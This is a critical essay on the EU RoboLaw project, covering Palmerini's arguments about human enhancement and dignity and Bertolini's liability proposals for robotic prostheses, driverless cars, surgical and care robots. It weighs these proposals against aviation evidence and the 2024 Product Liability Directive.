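Palmerini nevertheless thought that treating enhancement as a personal choice oversimplified the issue, because one person's enhancement can affect the rights of others and, if enough people choose it, the conditions on which a whole community depends. Suppose most workers in a warehouse accept exoskeletons that double what they can lift. Nobody orders the others to wear one, but the manager raises the targets and those who refuse fall behind. Palmerini called this pressure indirect coercion. She also feared that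 widespread enhancement would change what people regard as normal, so that an unenhanced body might come to seem disabled.

She therefore wanted the law to protect people who refuse enhancement, whom she called the "enhanced-not". They should be free to opt out, so alternatives must be available, and they should not face discrimination. Article 21 of the Charter does not name refusing enhancement as a ground of discrimination, but its list is open. Palmerini also mentioned Magna Cortica, a set of ethical rules proposed by a Californian think tank. It includes a right to modify oneself and also a right to refuse, in case people come to see refusal as irresponsible.

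Her example of refusal was the cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives deaf people a sense of sound. Some deaf people do not want one because they consider deafness a difference that is part of their identity, not a disability. Most doctors would call the implant therapy, so the example is not strictly about enhancement, but it strengthens her case, since a right to refuse a treatment that restores a function should also cover a device that adds one. It does not settle who should decide for a deaf child, whose parents often have to choose before the child can.

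Palmerini acknowledged that dignity has many meanings and relied on one of them, the uniqueness of each person. On this reading, dignity counts against interventions that make people more alike, such as removing unusual traits that others consider inefficient, but not against enhancement as such. Harbisson's antenna is compatible with dignity in this sense because it makes him more distinctive. A medical treatment could be incompatible with it. Leenes and colleagues raise this worry about Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, which might push young people towards a socially accepted average and make them less creative.

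This reading is attractive because it protects both people who change their bodies and people who refuse to. It is hard to apply to individuals, though, because one person who removes an unusual trait hardly reduces human variety. If a million people do so, they may reduce it a great deal, even if none of them has violated anyone's dignity. A legislator could therefore use the argument against a programme that pressed everyone towards the same body, but it would be weak grounds for stopping a single patient.

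Palmerini also rejected utilitarianism as a guide, arguing that it approves of enhancement "almost by definition". This is unfair, since a utilitarian would also count the harm from pressure and inequality. She argued more soundly that enhancement creates new weaknesses, such as dependence on the device, and a utilitarian could accept this point.

She recommended a public debate, more publicly funded research and EU guidelines. She considered most of the problems remote but wanted the EU to act in good time, partly because people could travel to another member state for a procedure that their own country banned.

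### Open debate and fixed rights

The ethical method in RoboLaw's D5.5 does without a general normative framework, while Palmerini's legal argument starts from one, the Charter. Leenes and colleagues describe a similar division within responsible innovation, between projects that apply a predefined set of values to a technology and projects that design a procedure in which participants identify the values as they go.

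The two approaches fit together best if the Charter limits the possible results and citizens choose among them through public debate. D5.5 rejects dependence on a single moral theory, but a regulator can comply with the Charter, which is law, without deciding which moral theory is correct. Citizens could debate whether a health service should pay for exoskeletons for healthy older workers, but they could not allow employers to force brain implants on their staff, because Article 3 protects the integrity of the body. Rights also make the debate fairer, since people cannot take part as equals if others may silence or exclude them.

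Leenes and colleagues take a similar position. They call European rights an "anchor point" for difficult choices, but they want regulators to keep reviewing the framework, since rights conflict and technology changes what people value. They warn that aims such as security tend to override other values when regulators make trade-offs.

In a later paper, *Foundational Questions About Values in Information Technology*, Battaglia (2023) argues that information technology supports the view that facts and values are entangled, and that a theory of values should draw on experience with this technology. If she is right, a regulator cannot assume that the meaning of dignity or autonomy will stay the same as technology develops. In an introduction to the same journal issue, *Ethics in Robotics and Intelligent Machines*, Battaglia, Henry and Pirni (2023) propose testing people's intuitions against other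 intuitions and against normative theories. This gives moral theory a larger role than it had in D5.5, which is probably an improvement, because a theory can expose inconsistencies in participants' views without dictating the result.

The reconciliation works least well when people disagree about what a right means. Dignity is supposed to limit the debate on enhancement, but Palmerini's reading of it is one of several, and people would need to debate which to adopt. Courts would eventually have to choose, and neither Palmerini's chapter nor the 2017 article explains how much weight a judge should give to the outcome of a public debate.

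This matters most for minorities. If most people had implants, even a fair and open debate could conclude that refusing one was irresponsible. Those who refused would then need rights that the majority could not easily reinterpret, but Leenes and colleagues want the framework to remain open to change. Lawmakers could accept changes that extend protection more readily than changes that reduce it. This would not settle every case, because a rule that protects unenhanced workers from competition may also restrict what enhanced workers can do with their own bodies.

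## Writing liability rules that protect people and encourage useful robots

RoboLaw's final step was to choose the rules, and its best-known proposals are about who pays when a robot injures someone. Palmerini's idea was that robots that serve fundamental rights should get favourable treatment. Bertolini applied this idea to compensation and concluded that some manufacturers should be protected from lawsuits.

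### From rights to favourable rules

A robot's serving a right is a reason to want it, but doesn't by itself justify changing liability law. Bertolini also had to show that existing law discourages companies from making such robots, and that other rules could fix this without making people less safe or leaving victims without compensation.

He called the discouragement a technology-chilling effect, meaning that legal risk deters potential makers of a useful technology, so it is delayed or lost. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. A company can accept this when it can estimate the cost and add it to the price. For a new kind of robot, it has no accident record on which to base an estimate, and if development is expensive and buyers are few, it may decide not to start.

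Liability law protects people from dangerous products, but it can also stifle innovation. Leenes and colleagues treat this as one of four dilemmas in regulating robots. For each technology, they would ask whether the current rules make products safer and whether there is a good policy reason to balance protection and innovation differently. They count a robot's "social desirability" as such a reason, but not its autonomy. They accept that this lets governments choose which technologies to favour.

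Their evidence for the chilling effect is rather weak. They cite American research that found no measurable effect of product liability on safety, and they note that in many EU countries few people have sued under the 1985 directive. So few lawsuits may suggest that other rules keep products safe, but they also suggest that manufacturers have little to fear. Volvo announced in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, and Leenes and colleagues report that other carmakers followed. Large companies with many customers can evidently bear the risk. A chilling effect is more plausible in a small market, such as the one for robotic prostheses.

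### Separating safety from compensation

Liability law normally gives manufacturers a reason to make safe products, through the threat of damages, and compensates people who are injured anyway. In the Parliament paper, Bertolini argued that product liability adds little to safety and compensates victims poorly. Because a design defect is hard to prove, much of the money goes to lawyers and experts, and some victims never sue.

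He proposed to separate the two. Safety would be covered by technical standards, which expert bodies would write for a narrow class of device, such as upper-limb prostheses, and update often. Legislation would require manufacturers to comply before selling anything. The European rules of 2014 were much broader. One directive covered both pacemakers and robotic limbs, and another covered both surgical gloves and exoskeletons. Meeting them also gave a manufacturer no protection if an accident happened later.

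For compensation, he considered three alternatives to ordinary product liability:

- a liability exemption, which stops victims from suing the manufacturer;
- a liability cap, which limits what the manufacturer can have to pay;
- a no-fault scheme, a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault or of a defect in the product.

An exemption alone leaves the victim without compensation, and a cap still requires the victim to sue. Bertolini therefore preferred to combine an exemption with insurance or a fund.

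The plan depends heavily on the standards. If the people writing a standard miss a danger, every manufacturer that follows it may sell the same dangerous product, and none of them will have to pay. In 2014 neither ISO nor the European standards bodies had a standard for robotic prostheses. The delays in writing standards for the AI Act suggest that standards would be hard to update often.

### The case of robotic prostheses

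A robotic arm translates signals from its wearer's nerves, muscles or brain into movements of its motors, and the translation can be wrong. Bertolini (2015), in *Robotic prostheses as products enhancing the rights of people with disabilities*, mentions experiments on monkeys in which the equipment interpreted signals correctly about 85% of the time. A longer signal improves accuracy, but waiting nine-tenths of a second for each movement would make the arm impractical for daily life.

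The harm an error causes depends on what the wearer is doing. A prosthetic hand that opens at the wrong moment may break a glass or, if the wearer is driving, cause a fatal crash. A manufacturer cannot foresee every use of the hand, so it cannot easily predict how much it might owe. Insurers face the same difficulty, and because there are few users, they have little data and few premiums to cover a large claim.

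A victim may also struggle to establish what caused an accident. Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who had lost both arms, drove a specially adapted car with two prostheses, one of them controlled by nerve signals. He died after a road accident in 2010. Bertolini used the case to show how hard it would be to find out whether a device had failed, the driver had made a mistake or something else had happened. He did not suggest that the prostheses were to blame.

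Bertolini based his case for special treatment of prostheses on Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU ratified in December 2010. The article commits governments to promoting the development, availability and use of new technologies suitable for disabled people, with priority for affordable ones. He thought this could require a favourable legal framework for prostheses, including different liability rules.

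Article 4 supports helping people get prostheses, but it gives little reason to change who is liable for them, because it does not mention liability. A government can comply by funding research or helping people buy devices. Bertolini's 2015 article itself cites a European Commission report that presents research funding as the EU's way of carrying out this duty. A liability exemption would also disadvantage the people the Convention protects, because the wearer of a faulty prosthetic arm would lose a claim that buyers of other faulty products keep.

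### How the no-fault scheme would work

The manufacturer would first have its prosthesis certified under the relevant standard, then pay a levy on each sale into a fund run or subsidized by the state. After an accident, the victim would apply to the fund, which would pay if the prosthesis was involved and nobody had caused the harm on purpose. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme of this type, and Bertolini also pointed to narrower ones in Sweden and France.

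In the 2015 article he added that the fund might pay for serious physical harm but not for other pain and suffering. A victim could still sue a manufacturer that had been grossly negligent or had known of the danger, if an initial review supported the claim.

| | Product liability under the 1985 directive | Bertolini's no-fault scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The manufacturer or its insurer | A fund financed by manufacturers and perhaps taxpayers |
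| What the victim must prove | Damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage | Harm in an accident that involved the prosthesis |
| Amount | Damages set by a court | Usually less, but paid sooner |
| Claim against the manufacturer | Yes | Only for gross negligence or known danger |

Suppose manufacturers sell 1,000 prostheses a year at €30,000 each, and experts expect them to cause €600,000 of harm. A levy to cover that harm would be €600 per device, or 2% of the price, before administrative costs. Few buyers would decide against a prosthesis over that amount.

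However, an average of €600,000 a year could also come from one €3 million accident every five years. If the accident happened in the first year, the fund would have collected only a fifth of the money. With sales of 100 devices a year and the same levy, it would need 50 years to collect enough. A small fund would therefore need a state guarantee, and the scheme would move much of the uncertainty from the manufacturer to taxpayers. That may be justified if it leads to better prostheses, but a government should count it as a subsidy.

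### Cars, surgical robots and care robots

Bertolini proposed different rules for the other applications. For driverless cars, either owners would have to buy insurance, or victims would claim from their own insurer or a fund. Manufacturers that met the technical standards could be exempt from liability. Private insurance is workable for cars because they have enough owners.

A patient injured in robotic surgery could sue the surgeon for negligence or the hospital for a machine failure, but not the manufacturer. The hospital could then recover the compensation from the manufacturer. Patients would also have a right to the data the robot recorded during the operation, which neither they nor hospitals could normally obtain.

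For care robots, Bertolini suggested a "black box" to record what the machine did and, in some cases, legal personhood. He meant personhood as a purely functional legal tool, like the legal personality of a company. Someone would give the robot a sum of money, to which it could add fees earned from its work, and victims would claim compensation from those funds. The robot would not need to be conscious or have rights of its own.

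The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", because humans are the responsible agents. This is a good objection to treating a robot as morally responsible, but a company is not a moral agent in the ordinary sense either, and the law still lets it own property and owe money. Bertolini's version has a more practical weakness. It shields the people behind the robot from liability, so if a robot that owns €20,000 causes €500,000 of harm, most of the harm goes uncompensated unless the law also requires insurance. Personhood would add little to that insurance, which he conceded could achieve some of the same results.

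### The evidence from American aviation

Bertolini cited an American law to show that liability exemptions need not make products more dangerous. He wrote in the Parliament paper and again on Robohub that the United States had exempted manufacturers of commercial aircraft from liability and that accidents had not increased. In the Parliament paper he added that the exemption had saved an industry close to collapse.

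The law is much narrower than this. The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (GARA) covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying scheduled services. It bars claims against the manufacturer only once the aircraft, or a replacement part that caused the accident, is more than 18 years old. People who were not on board can still sue, as can passengers travelling for emergency medical treatment and people harmed because the manufacturer concealed safety information from the regulator. Bertolini described the 18-year limit correctly in 2015, but Leenes and colleagues wrote of "commercial aviation" again in 2017.

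GARA does offer some support for the chilling effect. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) report in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that the manufacturers Cessna and Beech had left the market because of liability and resumed production soon after the law passed. But these companies faced claims over aircraft they had sold decades earlier, while a company starting to make prostheses has no old products that could lead to claims.

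The evidence on safety is less helpful to Bertolini. Helland and Tabarrok compared aircraft younger and older than 18 years and found that accidents became less likely once owners could no longer sue. The reduction was about 13.6%, according to a passage from the later version of their study quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). Owners flew less overall and less often at night, and they took more care, for instance by wearing seat belts and filing flight plans.

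The manufacturers had designed these aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so the exemption could not affect the original design. Helland and Tabarrok chose the comparison because this let them isolate the behaviour of owners. Their results therefore cannot show what manufacturers would do if new products were exempt. Leenes and colleagues went too far when they inferred that manufacturers' investment in safety had not declined.

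Helland and Tabarrok's theoretical model supports the opposite conclusion. In it, a manufacturer spends on safety until one more dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. That saving is the size of the loss, times the share the manufacturer bears, times the reduction in the chance of an accident. A full exemption cuts the manufacturer's share to zero, so liability no longer gives it any reason to spend. A levy set as a fixed percentage of the price has the same defect, because careful and careless manufacturers pay the same rate. The fund could charge more to companies with worse records, but when there are few devices and accidents are rare, it might take years to tell whether a bad record is due to the design or to chance.

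Prosthesis wearers also differ from pilots, who can avoid an accident by cancelling a night flight. Someone who avoids accidents by using an artificial arm less loses part of the benefit that justified the special rules.

### Immunity, compensation and subsidy

RoboLaw's researchers disagreed about immunity from liability. Koops and colleagues considered a proposal by the American law professor Ryan Calo to give makers of personal robots limited immunity, and rejected such immunity where industrial robots injure workers. They argued that the need for innovation could not override workers' right, under Article 31 of the Charter, to conditions that respect their health and safety.

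However, they accepted workers' compensation, under which an employer that has followed the safety rules escapes liability and the injured worker receives a partial payment. They acknowledged that the result might resemble immunity. They disagree with Bertolini less than it seems, because he also wanted compensation to accompany any exemption for prostheses, and both positions rule out an exemption that leaves the victim with nothing.

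A subsidy could serve the same right without removing the victim's claim. In the invented example, the state could spend €600,000 a year on manufacturers' liability insurance instead of putting it into a fund. If no insurer would offer a policy, the state could cover claims above, say, €1 million. Manufacturers would know the most they could lose from an accident and would still have a reason to prevent smaller losses.

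This kind of subsidy would not help a victim who cannot prove a defect. A fund could, by paying the victim first and then recovering the money from the manufacturer if an investigation found a defect. Bertolini objected to a similar arrangement for cars, arguing that manufacturers would still face the lawsuits that deter them. But the state could limit that risk too, by covering the largest claims. The case for a fund is therefore much stronger than the case for an exemption, and a regulator could create a fund without granting an exemption.

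### What Parliament and the EU did next

Mady Delvaux, who credited RoboLaw with laying the "cornerstone" of Parliament's work, was cautious about personhood for robots. She told Robohub in 2016 that lawmakers should first deal with immediate problems such as self-driving cars and drones, and that an "e-personality" could be an option later.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution based on her report, prioritized civil liability, as RoboLaw had. Its reason for changing the law differed from RoboLaw's. Parliament argued that ordinary rules would not be enough once robots made autonomous decisions, and it asked the Commission for common definitions of smart robots. Bertolini had rejected both a general definition and the idea that autonomy alone justifies special rules.

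In paragraph 59 of the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for those who pay into a fund. The last was to eventually create a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they cause. Bertolini's proposal had a similar purpose, but he would have granted the status wherever it was a convenient way to organize payment, while Parliament tied it to how advanced a robot is. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission did not propose electronic personhood.

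Palmerini discussed the resolution that November in *Regulating Robotics in Europe*, subtitled "a Perplexed View". She considered whether robotics was a matter for European law at all, and addressed the criticism that RoboLaw showed "robotic exceptionalism", the belief that robots differ enough from earlier technologies to need special law. She also examined the main alternatives: filling gaps in existing law, taking a "horizontal" approach across robotics, and writing separate rules for each sector.

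The EU eventually reformed product liability for all products at once. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 one, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The old rules still apply to products put on the market before then. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when deciding whether it is defective.

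The law went the opposite way from RoboLaw on the central question of protecting manufacturers. The new directive forbids member states to exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under its rules, so a country could not on its own adopt Bertolini's exemption for prostheses. The 1985 directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro). The new directive removes that option. It lets countries use compensation funds, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Bertolini had wanted a partly public fund to replace the claim against the manufacturer.

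The reform does address his other complaint, that victims struggle to prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. This is a real improvement for the wearer of a robotic arm, though a fund would still be simpler and quicker. The directive makes no allowance for how socially desirable a product is, so the maker of a prosthesis faces the same basic rules as the maker of a robotic toy.

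The Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove claims based on fault, for example against a business that used an AI system carelessly. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still mostly governs such claims, so a patient suing a surgeon over a robotic operation may face different rules in Italy and Germany. In 2014 Bertolini had asked for a uniform European standard for surgeons. In a 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, he argued for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. This would keep his earlier aim of giving victims a simple claim, but by making the operator liable rather than by setting up a fund.
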